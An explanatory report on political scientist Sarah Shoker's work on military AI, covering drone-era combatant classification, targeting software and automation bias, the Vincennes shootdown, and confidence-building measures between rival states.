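# Sarah Shoker's views on military uses of AI and national security

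## Sarah Shoker's work and the terms it uses

Sarah Shoker is a political scientist who writes about how armed forces tell combatants from civilians and what happens when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over part of that work. Shoker led the Geopolitics Team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for about three years and left in June 2025. Their first public writing was academic work on American drone warfare, and since early 2026 they have published criticism of how AI companies deal with military customers.

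Shoker's early work is mostly about people, namely the drone crews and analysts who watched video and decided whom to treat as an enemy. The technology has changed a good deal since then. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that by 2026 American forces were using foundation models to identify and rank targets in a war with Iran. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

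### Career

Shoker earned bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Saskatchewan and a doctorate in political science at McMaster University. The doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2018), starts with a 2012 New York Times report that the Obama administration was excluding "military-age males" from its count of civilians killed by drones. The US military uses the phrase for boys and men of about sixteen and over, including civilians, whom American forces treated differently in conflict zones. This puzzled Shoker because the Army and Marine Corps' counterinsurgency manual told commanders that they needed the population's support to win.

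Shoker then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Waterloo. The Org's *Sarah Shoker Ph D*, an entry in a commercial directory of company staff, dates it from August 2019 to September 2021. The entry also lists some teaching at McMaster and a company called Glassbox Inc., which Shoker founded and ran. Directories of this kind are often wrong in the details, but the publisher's page for Shoker's book confirms the Waterloo post. The academic publisher Palgrave Macmillan released the book, *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, in 2020. It covers the same ground as the thesis and closes with a discussion of AI and of autonomy in weapons.

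Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021. The company's Geopolitics Team was part of its larger policy research group. *Sarah Shoker*, a contributor profile from those years on the national security website Lawfare, says the team studied the effect of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) on international security. Husan Chahal, one of the team's researchers, described its work as partly internal, to inform the company, and partly external, to inform others in the field.

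At OpenAI, Shoker commented on drafts of military-use policies, which are an AI company's published rules on what armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with its models. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, an essay on Substack, they recall being "often tapped to provide 'feedback' on military usage policies" (the inner quotation marks are Shoker's). Nothing in the essay suggests that they had the final word. After leading the Geopolitics Team, they worked on two other OpenAI teams before leaving the company.

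Since then Shoker has held posts at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (March 2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called Shoker a Senior Research Scholar at Berkeley. By August 2026 Shoker and Dorsey gave Shoker's title as Senior Non-Resident Fellow in artificial intelligence at the university's Risk and Security Lab.

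### The public sources and how far each can be trusted

Only the thesis, the book and the Substack essay are both substantial and wholly Shoker's own. The thesis studies official categories and the bureaucracy that used them, and Shoker states outright that its goal is not to establish how many civilians died. For numbers, Shoker relies on others, mainly the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that recorded drone strikes. The thesis is therefore a better source on how American agencies classified people than on how many of those people they killed. The thesis and the book also predate the use of foundation models in targeting, so applying their argument to the systems of 2026 extends it, even when Shoker does so.

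Shoker labels the essay as opinion and says it draws only on public reporting, though it includes a few first-hand recollections. Shoker recalls that OpenAI banned military use completely when Shoker joined, that OpenAI dropped the ban in 2024, and that employees of AI companies had been asking Shoker whether a contract limited to "lawful purposes" protects against misuse. Shoker wrote the essay in a hurry, during a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over what the military could do with Anthropic's models. Shoker refers to 26 February as "yesterday", also mentions a news report from Friday the 27th, and later added a response to OpenAI's statement about its own Pentagon deal. The essay is a good record of what Shoker thought that weekend, but a weaker source on the terms of the contracts, which were still coming out.

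*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) needs more care as evidence of Shoker's views, because it is the proceedings of a workshop and has 23 named authors with ten affiliations between them. Five of the authors, including Shoker, worked at OpenAI, and others came from Anthropic, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. Shoker is listed first, and the Lawfare profile points readers to the paper as research Shoker co-authored, so it would be odd to treat it as unrelated to Shoker's views. But its proposals are what a mixed group was willing to publish together, and Shoker may not have originated a given proposal or held it strongly.

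The August 2026 article has a milder version of the same problem. Shoker wrote it with Jessica Dorsey, an assistant professor of international law at Utrecht University, for Opinio Juris, an international law website that Dorsey helps to edit. Much of it is legal argument, and a reader cannot tell which of the two supplied which sentence. Shoker certainly agrees with the complaints it repeats from the essay, such as that the public learns very little from companies' stated limits. It is safer to credit both writers with the finer points about what the law requires.

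There is little record of Shoker's spoken views. The Brussels think tank Bruegel released a podcast with Shoker on 22 August 2023, the same month as the workshop paper. The episode listing, *Sarah Shoker*, says only that the conversation explored geopolitics and AI "in defence, diplomacy, and decision-making". In March 2026 Shoker appeared on Jon Stewart's *The Weekly Show* with Paul Scharre, an executive vice president at CNAS. The CNAS summary covers weapons, company contracts and the prospects for regulation without separating the two guests' views. Neither summary is enough to attribute a particular opinion to Shoker. Hayden Field's (2026) article for The Verge, *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, is more useful because it quotes Shoker directly. In it, Shoker goes through an OpenAI spokesperson's statement and picks out the qualifying words that keep it from being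 a complete prohibition.

There seems to be little else of substance. Almost nothing from Shoker's years at OpenAI is by Shoker alone. This gap matters most for their views on conflict between states, the subject of the workshop paper.

### The basic terms

The principle of distinction in the law of war requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants. They may target a gunman firing from a roof but not the baker in the shop below. Shoker quotes Samuel Jones, who explains that the rules are meant to give each individual "a single identity", either combatant or civilian. This is easiest when fighters wear uniforms. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan mostly did not, so American forces had to infer a person's status from other signs. Even when a target is lawful, the rule of precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, and proportionality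 forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

The collateral damage count, the official tally of civilians killed or harmed in attacks on military targets, depends on who counts as a civilian. In 2016 the US government admitted to between 64 and 116 civilian deaths from its strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated 380 to 801. Their totals for fighters and civilians together were much closer, at least 2,436 from the government and at least 2,753 from the Bureau. Shoker treats this as a case where a small difference in definition greatly changes the numbers.

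The figures don't fully support that reading. The two minimum totals differ by 317, and the two minimum civilian counts differ by 316. Subtracting the civilians from each total leaves almost the same minimum number of dead fighters, 2,372 and 2,373. On the minimums, the Bureau recorded about 300 deaths that were missing from the government's total, which would explain the gap without anyone having relabelled civilians as fighters. The Bureau's upper figure of 801 civilians leaves plenty of room for a dispute about definitions as well, but these totals alone cannot show how much of the undercount came from the military-age male category.

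A signature strike targets unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants. In a strike on a named person, analysts know whom they are looking for, such as a commander whose phone they have followed to a house. They may have the wrong house or the wrong phone, but they have a definite claim to check. In a signature strike, they might see several armed men gather at a compound that fighters have used before, and attack without knowing who any of them are. Village guards could fit that pattern just as well.

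The kill chain is the sequence from finding and identifying a target to striking it and assessing the result. In the thesis, Shoker uses an older military phrase, "sensor to shooter", for the part that leads from surveillance to attack, and describes why officials wanted to automate it. The US Air Force collected about 24 years of video in 2009 alone, far more than its analysts could watch, so people were slowing the process. Drones did not reduce the number of staff needed either. By the Air Force's own figures, keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, compared with about 100 for an F-16 fighter jet mission.

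The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, is a current example. It draws on more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarises. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added foundation models, including Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. Much of the gain comes in the early steps that officers call "find and fix", before anyone authorises a strike. Shoker and Dorsey give a figure of roughly 1,000 targets a day for AI systems in the Iran war. This need not contradict Manson, whose figures are for what the platform can process, not what a campaign generates.

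An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. An example is a drone that circles over an area, detects a radar and dives on it unprompted. A decision-support system is software that sorts data, flags targets or suggests actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* lists satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications as typical inputs, and target recommendations among the outputs. Software that ranks fifty buildings as likely weapons stores, for an officer to approve or reject one by one, is a decision-support system even if the ranking is poor.

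The difference is clear on paper, but in practice it depends on what the officer does with the ranking and how much time there is to do it. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in the Gaza war had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, goes further and calls the distinction superficial. Khlaaf argues that often the only difference between the two kinds of system is a human who is likely to suffer from automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. On this view, a model too unreliable to run a weapon alone is also too unreliable to recommend targets to someone who will mostly agree with it.

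That last step seems too quick. A person who rejects even some of the bad recommendations makes the combined system safer than the model by itself, so a model could be unfit to act alone but tolerable when a person reviews its recommendations. Only tests under realistic conditions could show how many bad recommendations people catch at 20 seconds each, and Shoker and Dorsey complain that the usual tests of foundation models do not measure this.

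### The main claims

Shoker makes three main claims. The first is that defence and intelligence professionals have used assumptions about gender, age, religion and race to decide who is a combatant, and that automated targeting may repeat their mistakes. The second, which Shoker has argued mainly with co-authors, is that AI could help push rival states into a conflict that neither wants, and that governments and companies could reduce this danger through confidence-building measures. These are usually voluntary steps, such as a hotline or an exchange of data, that make rivals' behaviour more predictable to each other. The third is that the leading AI companies have no coherent policies on military use, keep the wording vague to preserve their leaders' options, and should tell the public and their own employees far more plainly what they allow.

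## Why automated targeting may misclassify civilians as combatants

In the 2018 thesis, Shoker argues that American agencies treated boys and men as enemies on thin evidence, and that automated targeting software built on the same assumptions would do the same. Such software could misclassify a farmer as a combatant even if it worked exactly as its designers intended.

### The category and the counting rule

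The term "military-age male" describes only a person's sex and apparent age. A combatant, loosely, is someone the law of war allows an enemy to attack, usually because they belong to an armed force or take part in the fighting. A thirty-year-old man who drives a taxi is a military-age male and a civilian. One veteran, whom Shoker calls Alex, said that the label "didn't imply they were combatants"; troops used it to decide whom to watch.

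In 2012, the New York Times reported that the US government in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant. *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes*, an article from the British charity Action on Armed Violence, quotes the only exception from the newspaper's report: "explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent". The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires the opposite, that a person whose status is in doubt be counted as a civilian.

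Officials disputed the report, which an aide to President Obama called a "wild oversimplification". Another official said the government did assume that all the fighting-age men in a house were involved if it knew that people there were building explosives or plotting an attack. In May 2013 the White House stated in a footnote that it did not deem every military-aged male near a target a combatant. Acheson, Moyes and Nash (2014), in *Sex and Drone Strikes*, point out that the footnote applied only outside "areas of active hostilities" and left unclear whether it was about choosing targets or counting the dead. A presumption about men in a bomb workshop is much easier to defend than one about every man in a strike zone, and the public record does not show how often officials applied the broader one.

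A person's sex can affect decisions when commanders choose a target, when planners estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and when officials count the dead. The newspaper described only the counting, which happens after a strike and so cannot change who died in it. But the count can affect later strikes, because a campaign that records few civilian deaths looks precise. It could also affect software if developers train it on records of past strikes.

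Shoker considers the simpler explanation that officials adopted the rule to give the public a low number. Shoker replies that leaving out women over sixteen as well would have lowered the number further. When people object that nobody would have believed there were so many female fighters, Shoker answers that this concedes the point about gender. Officials also used the category inside their agencies, and Shoker never found a spokesperson using it to promote a policy. Officials may still have wanted good publicity, but that alone does not explain why the rule distinguished men from women.

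### What the drone veterans described

The official and independent death counts are not enough to determine how much the rule mattered, because much of the gap between them could be people missing from the official total. Much of the argument therefore depends on the interviews.

Shoker interviewed six people who had served in counterinsurgency or drone operations, mostly by encrypted phone call, for one and a half to three hours each. Appeals on Reddit largely failed, but Shoker had more success with veterans who had already spoken to the media, and they introduced others (snowball sampling). Most of the six had left the military partly because they were critical of the operations. Shoker defends relying on them by arguing that officials already dominate press coverage, and reports that the six never contradicted one another about events. Their agreement is only weak evidence that their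 accounts are accurate, because people who know each other or have read the same press accounts tend to agree.

They described crews who read a lot into small signs. Two said they could tell men from women by their walk. One said that "women don't go outside", so crews assumed the people they saw outdoors were men. Another, Corey, explained that Afghans often worked their fields at night in summer, but that night work in winter looked suspicious. Corey also said that age never came up when crews received a target's description. Only one of the six, Kris, could say why the military-age male category existed. A commander had told Kris that in some cultures a boy becomes a man when he can no longer sit with the women, at around twelve.

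Kris also recalled a first missile strike, on men under a tree near a firefight. Colleagues confirmed that the men had weapons, but Kris thought they "could have been carrying sticks". Even if they did have guns, many Afghan men carried them for protection. Kris said crews could attack once they were more than 45 percent sure that the people below were not civilians, which would have let them attack people who were more likely than not to be civilians. Kris was unsure of the exact number, and Alex remembered a much stricter practice, in which a strike needed three separate messages that did not contradict each other. Alex added that the rules became much tighter in 2010 and 2011. Six interviews are too few to show which experience was typical.

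The clearest case is from November 2002, when the CIA killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, in Yemen, along with the other men in his car. The women in the group had moved to a second vehicle. One official said that "if the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired". Al-Harithi was a known target, and his sex had little to do with that, but the case shows that the CIA was willing to fire with other men in the car and would not have done so if the women had stayed.

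### From analysts' assumptions to software

Commanders order signature strikes based on a pattern of behaviour that analysts have reported and a theory about what sort of person behaves that way, usually without being able to cite a hostile act. Shoker objects that the United States thereby punishes people before they have done anything wrong.

Shoker argues that the theory comes largely from beliefs about gender, age and Muslim societies. These include the beliefs that men belong outdoors and women at home, and that a boy who has joined the men is old enough for war. Crews applied these beliefs across countries that had little in common. One interviewee remarked that analysts could switch from watching Afghanistan to watching Yemen by walking to a different screen.

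Such beliefs could enter software through its labels, the answers that developers give a program to learn from, or through its definition of what is normal. A 2014 plan by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, described future algorithms that would help analysts "quantify and characterize 'normal'" and detect departures from it. A display for the Gorgon Stare camera system already highlighted gatherings of people, but a gathering may be a wedding or a council of elders. Malik Jalal, from Waziristan in Pakistan, survived several attempts on his life and said that the Americans had mistaken his peace committee for a front for the Taliban.

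Mistakes of this kind are hard to contest because the government has not published its criteria for signature strikes, companies may own the code, and a numerical score looks more objective than an analyst's hunch. Shoker concludes that automated drones will not obviously reduce civilian casualties unless the United States first rethinks its view of men as risks. She leaves open whether automation would make things worse. Shoker had seen no military training data and concedes that outsiders could not be certain which behaviours the algorithms would treat as risky.

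An invented example shows how the labels could cause misclassification. A strike kills ten people: two men whom analysts knew to be fighters, five unidentified men, a sixteen-year-old boy and two women. A simple classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, labels every male a combatant and every female a civilian.

| Who died | Number | Label under the counting rule | Label if everyone unidentified is a civilian | Classifier's answer |
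|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fighters | 2 | Combatant | Combatant | Combatant |
| Unidentified men | 5 | Combatant | Civilian | Combatant |
| Boy of sixteen | 1 | Combatant | Civilian | Combatant |
| Women | 2 | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian |
| **Civilian dead** | | **2** | **8** | **2** |

The classifier scores ten out of ten against the counting rule's labels, but against the other labels it makes six errors, each of which turns a civilian into a combatant. The other labels may also be wrong, since some of the five men could have been fighters. But the score against the counting rule's labels would be perfect whether all five were fighters or none were, so a developer with only those labels could not notice the problem. Deleting sex from the data would not help much either, because the program could infer it from gait, clothing and time spent outdoors.

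### The analogy with recidivism scores

Shoker supports the point about hidden proxies with an example from criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied a program, made by the company Northpointe, that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. The questionnaire did not ask about race, but the results differed by race. Shoker writes that the program predicted black defendants were twice as likely to reoffend as white defendants whose crimes were equally severe. ProPublica's best-known finding was slightly different in that it covered only people who did not reoffend, among whom the program had rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones.

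Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's are both reasonable, but statisticians later proved that an imperfect score generally cannot meet both when the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Shoker's thesis presents only ProPublica's side.

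The missing half of the dispute supports Shoker's argument. In another invented case, a district has 1,000 men, 100 of them fighters, and 1,000 women, 10 of them fighters. A program finds 80 percent of the fighters of each sex, and half the people it flags in each group are fighters. So it flags 160 men, 80 of them civilians, and 16 women, 8 of them civilians. This is fair by Northpointe's standard, because a flag is equally reliable for either sex. But the program has wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the civilian men and less than 1 percent of the civilian women. Most of the wrongly flagged civilians are men, even though no person has mislabelled anyone.

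The analogy is also weaker because outsiders would find it much harder to audit a targeting program. ProPublica could compare the scores with whether released defendants were arrested again, but nobody can observe what a man killed in a signature strike would have done.

### Whether SKYNET chose targets

Shoker's most frequent military example is SKYNET, a National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for suspected militants. Shoker describes it as creating a profile of "killable" enemies, and takes much of this account from *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016), an article for the technology site Ars Technica.

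The agency's June 2012 slides, which Edward Snowden leaked and the press published as *SKYNET* (2015), describe a narrower task under the title "Courier Detection via Machine Learning". Analysts started with a handful of phones that belonged to known al-Qaeda couriers and wanted to search about 55 million phones for others used in similar ways. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) cites a false-positive rate of 0.008 percent in some cases. This is the share of innocent phones that the program wrongly flags, and it would be about 4,400 out of 55 million. The true figure could be higher. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the algorithm.

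Being wrongly flagged as a courier does not necessarily get someone killed, however. Intelligence agencies value couriers mainly because they may lead to someone more senior, which is a reason to follow them rather than kill them. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites both Ball's criticism and Martin Robbins of The Guardian, who challenged the press accounts of the program. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. His statement shows that the government used such records in killing people, but not that it used SKYNET's scores. No public document seems to show that SKYNET picked anyone for a strike.

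The program's most famous result was a very high score for Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who travelled often and met militants to interview them. The Intercept (2015) reported that an NSA slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and gave his terrorist watch list number. Since he had a watch list number, the label probably did not come from the algorithm alone, and its basis was unclear. Zaidan was alive three years after the slide, when he told The Intercept that monitoring journalists was "absolutely immoral". His case is good evidence that a program can confuse a reporter's habits with a militant's, but it has little to do with gender and is not an example of automated killing.

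Phone data has since been used more directly in targeting. The Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *Israel’s AI Kill List in Lebanon w/ Nabih Bulos* discusses a May 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation into Israeli targeting that relied on phone surveillance. The episode's summary gives no error rate.

### Ronald Arkin's case for robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known counterargument. As Shoker reports it, Arkin argues that soldiers routinely break the rules of war and that human senses are unreliable in the confusion of battle. Robots, he argues, could work longer and more precisely, and would follow the laws of war because they were programmed to. In his view, imperfect robots would be acceptable if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

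Shoker answers that much of the harm to boys and men came from officials who were following procedure. Lawyers reviewed strikes, and commanders cited the principle of distinction. The category "military-age male" does not appear in the Geneva Conventions, but American officials used it while trying to comply with them. A robot with the same instructions would consistently repeat the same errors. Shoker also cites the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who criticised a similar claim that robot soldiers would never commit rape. Carpenter replied that states sometimes order rape in war, and a machine that follows orders would not prevent this.

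This is a good reply to one half of Arkin's argument. It does not address the other half, about soldiers who shoot civilians out of panic or revenge, where an obedient machine might well do better. There is also no technical reason why a program could not treat everyone as a civilian in case of doubt, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt is enough, which is a policy choice. Shoker would prefer to end the development of autonomous weapons, but the reply to Arkin does not depend on that view.

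Some evidence in the thesis supports Arkin. Shoker accepts the majority view among researchers that drones kill fewer civilians than conventional air strikes, and cites a 28 percent fall in civilian deaths in Afghanistan after General Stanley McChrystal made drones part of his strategy. Shoker attributes this to smaller missiles rather than better identification of targets. A technology can therefore save lives even if the rules for choosing targets remain as bad as before.

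Shoker supports the claim that drones are imprecise by citing a "precision rate" of 3.45 percent, from strikes in which 1,147 people died in the pursuit of 41 militants. Everyone except the 41 counts as a mistake in this calculation. Some of the others were probably fighters whose names nobody knew, so the figure is weak evidence of how many were civilians.

### Research on decision-support systems

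Most of the software now in use recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person, so whether that person catches the errors matters as much as the software's accuracy. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that officers may let a targeting system choose who lives or dies, and that the way the system presents a recommendation can incline them to accept it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) likewise questions whether such systems merely assist.

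*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes behavioural research on automation bias in the military as limited, so there is less experimental evidence than these warnings might suggest. In the paper's experiment, future US officers and members of the public identify a hypothetical target with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The design also allows for the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

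Jessica Dorsey, Shoker's later co-author, has developed the point about false objectivity furthest, in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2025). Dorsey traces the American habit of turning judgements about war into numbers back to Vietnam, where the Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on enemy presence and government control. The scores rested on subjective reports, and officials manipulated the data. A more recent example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States introduced in 2011 to set how many civilian deaths a commander could accept in a planned strike without asking a superior. Dorsey fears that such a number anchors commanders' judgement, so that they come to see any strike below it as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018, though Dorsey thinks they still influence allied forces.

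A cut-off also makes the definition of a civilian more important. Suppose the strike in the first invented example was still being planned, and the commander's limit was five expected civilian deaths. If planners counted unidentified males as combatants, they would expect two civilian deaths, and the commander could approve the strike alone. If they counted those males as civilians, they would expect eight, and the decision would go to a superior.

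Dorsey's article is a legal and historical analysis, mainly of proportionality. It supports Shoker's view that numbers can discourage people from questioning a decision. It does not test whether targeting software mistakes men for fighters more often than it does women, and there seem to be no public figures on that. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, Brianna Rosen argues that AI let Israel pursue junior militants in Gaza whom it would once have ignored, and that the faster pace made targets harder to verify. But Rosen adds that the accuracy of the Israeli systems is unclear. The recent research makes Shoker's conclusion more plausible, mainly by giving reasons to doubt human review, but the claim about gender still rests on older evidence from the drone wars.

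Dorsey recommends that armed forces compare the civilian harm they expected from a strike with the harm they find afterwards, using the same measures for both. This could expose a bad classifier if investigators find out who the dead were. If they used the counting rule instead, they would record two civilian deaths in the invented strike, the same number as expected, and the software would seem to have made no mistakes.

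## Escalation between states and measures to prevent it

The 2023 workshop paper is about governments misreading what a rival state has done or intends to do, which is a different kind of misjudgement from the one in the drone wars. Shoker and colleagues focused mainly on foundation models, but they called these models' risks "nascent or empirically unconfirmed" and argued largely from accidents with older technology.

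### How AI could lead to unwanted conflict

The paper takes three definitions from Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military AI. An accident occurs when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation occurs when leaders or operators use a system badly and intensify a conflict without meaning to. Unintentional conflict can occur when uncertainty about how an algorithm behaves prevents states from signalling clearly to each other.

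A hypothetical border crisis shows the difference. Each side uses a foundation model to summarise its sensor reports. If one model's summary includes a missile launch that no sensor recorded, that is an accident. If the model works properly but a general uses it to guess the enemy's intentions, a task it hasn't been tested for, and attacks because of its answer, that is inadvertent escalation. If one side turns its patrol drones back as a peaceful gesture and the other mistakes this for a software fault, the signal has failed, and unintentional conflict may follow. Better testing could prevent the accident and better training could prevent the misuse, but the two sides would have to communicate to clear up the confusion about the drones.

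The workshop participants concentrated on doubts about whether content is real and about who or what made a decision. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. The paper predicts fakes that can hold a conversation, and series of fakes released between real events to build up a false history. When software recommends an action and an officer approves it, a rival may be unable to tell a deliberate order from an operator's mistake or a software fault. In 2021, a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon, but specialists disputed the description.

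Some participants also worried that accurate information could lead to escalation. Nuclear powers keep missile submarines at sea so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them. Enough submarines would survive a surprise attack to strike back, which supports strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. If machine learning made sensors good enough to find the submarines, a government might fear losing its missiles and be tempted to use them early.

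Shoker and colleagues still think that accurate information usually favours peace, but none of their measures would deal with the submarine problem, because it does not come from a misunderstanding. After Shoker had left OpenAI, its staff wrote about deterrence again in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which used interviews with senior national security leaders to examine how AI could strengthen or threaten it.

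### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The paper's chief example is the shooting down of an Iran Air Airbus on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, then the most advanced air defence system. According to Shoker and colleagues, Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected the error, but the crew kept relying on the first identification. They add that the commander of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, recognised a civilian plane but trusted Aegis more than his own judgement. They treat the case as a warning against trusting a machine too much and being reluctant to contest its decisions.

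The official inquiry contradicts much of this account. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that its data were accurate. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was the crew's job.

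An operator made the first mistake when he left a device that reads aircraft identification signals set to the range of the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airfield. The device probably picked up a military plane on the ground. The operator attributed that signal to the airliner and announced that it was an F-14 fighter. Crew members then began to report that the plane was descending toward the ship, although the ship's recordings show that it never stopped climbing.

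| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed at launch | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | Military and civilian | Civilian only |

The captain, William Rogers, had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds when he decided to fire, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. His air defence adviser had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him but did not check it. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit this expectation. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought that the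 last false report might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought that it probably had not decided the outcome, since a hostile plane could also have attacked from the true altitude.

The US military was investigating itself, and it had reason to protect Aegis, an expensive system. Time reported in 1988 that senior Navy officers had feared for weeks that Aegis would be blamed. But people on the USS Sides also remembered the plane climbing to about 11,000 feet, so the main finding does not depend only on the Vincennes's recordings.

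The design of the Aegis system contributed to the crew's mistakes. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, reports that Rogers asked about the plane using a tracking number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet. That jet was descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the answer he received correctly described the wrong aircraft. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed, and Crowe recommended redesigning the displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon also planned psychological tests for Aegis operators.

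The mistake is strange because the workshop paper cites both the inquiry and Cox's history. Excessive trust does explain what happened on the Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, thought the plane was an airliner, but Cox writes that he assumed the Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his assessment. The crew of the Vincennes paid too little attention to correct information from a machine. By the paper's own definitions, the shootdown is closer to inadvertent escalation. It was not an accident, because nothing malfunctioned. Cox reports that Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate.

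The 1988 Aegis case complicates the advice in Shoker's August 2023 podcast with Bruegel, *Artificial Intelligence in defence, diplomacy, and decision-making*. The episode summary, in the host's words rather than Shoker's, describes a role for AI in foreign policy decisions and prediction that complements human reasoning rather than replacing it. Aegis did complement human reasoning, and the people using it made the fatal errors. The advice is sound, but it would be more useful if it specified which human beliefs an officer should check against the machine, and when.

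### The proposed measures

Officials of rival states can use a hotline to tell each other who or what caused an incident, and which further acts would bring retaliation. This reduces doubt about who made a decision, but only if the other side answers. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in February 2023, China's military declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues quote researchers who thought that Chinese officers saw such contacts as a disadvantage and as permission for the US to act more boldly, or feared being blamed for a mistake. If there are three major military powers, one might also exploit the calls between the other two.

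The caller also has to know what happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe's first public statement on Flight 655 described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The inquiry found that the plane was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. An American official who had called Tehran that day would probably have passed on the false version in good faith.

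Incident sharing is slower but could correct such errors. The parties exchange reports of failures and near misses, as airlines do, so that a rival can recognise a known fault instead of mistaking it for an attack. Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already proposed such an agreement for autonomous military systems, especially in the air and at sea. As an example of a lesson worth sharing, the paper cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose new touchscreen controls confused the crew and contributed to a collision that killed ten sailors in 2017. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident or why a state would admit to one. They also did not know how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

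A system card is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, its limits and what testers found. For military systems, the paper recommends that the cards also cover the risk of operators relying on the model too much. If a system behaved strangely, a rival could consult its card to see whether the behaviour matches a known weakness. But outsiders often cannot verify a card, partly because it may describe the base model while the public uses a version with extra safety training. Armed forces may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A government that wants to reveal less could publish only its testing procedures, or the names of the officials who must approve a system.

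Provenance tools and watermarks are meant to help people judge whether content is real. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, sets standards for attaching a cryptographic record of a file's origin and edits. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Compressing an image or rewording a text can remove some watermarks. People can also add a watermark to authentic content, so a real video of an attack could pass for a fake. Some states may not want these tools because they prefer methods that nobody can trace to them. A government can still start alone by marking its own diplomatic material, but this would not help anyone judge an unmarked video from elsewhere.

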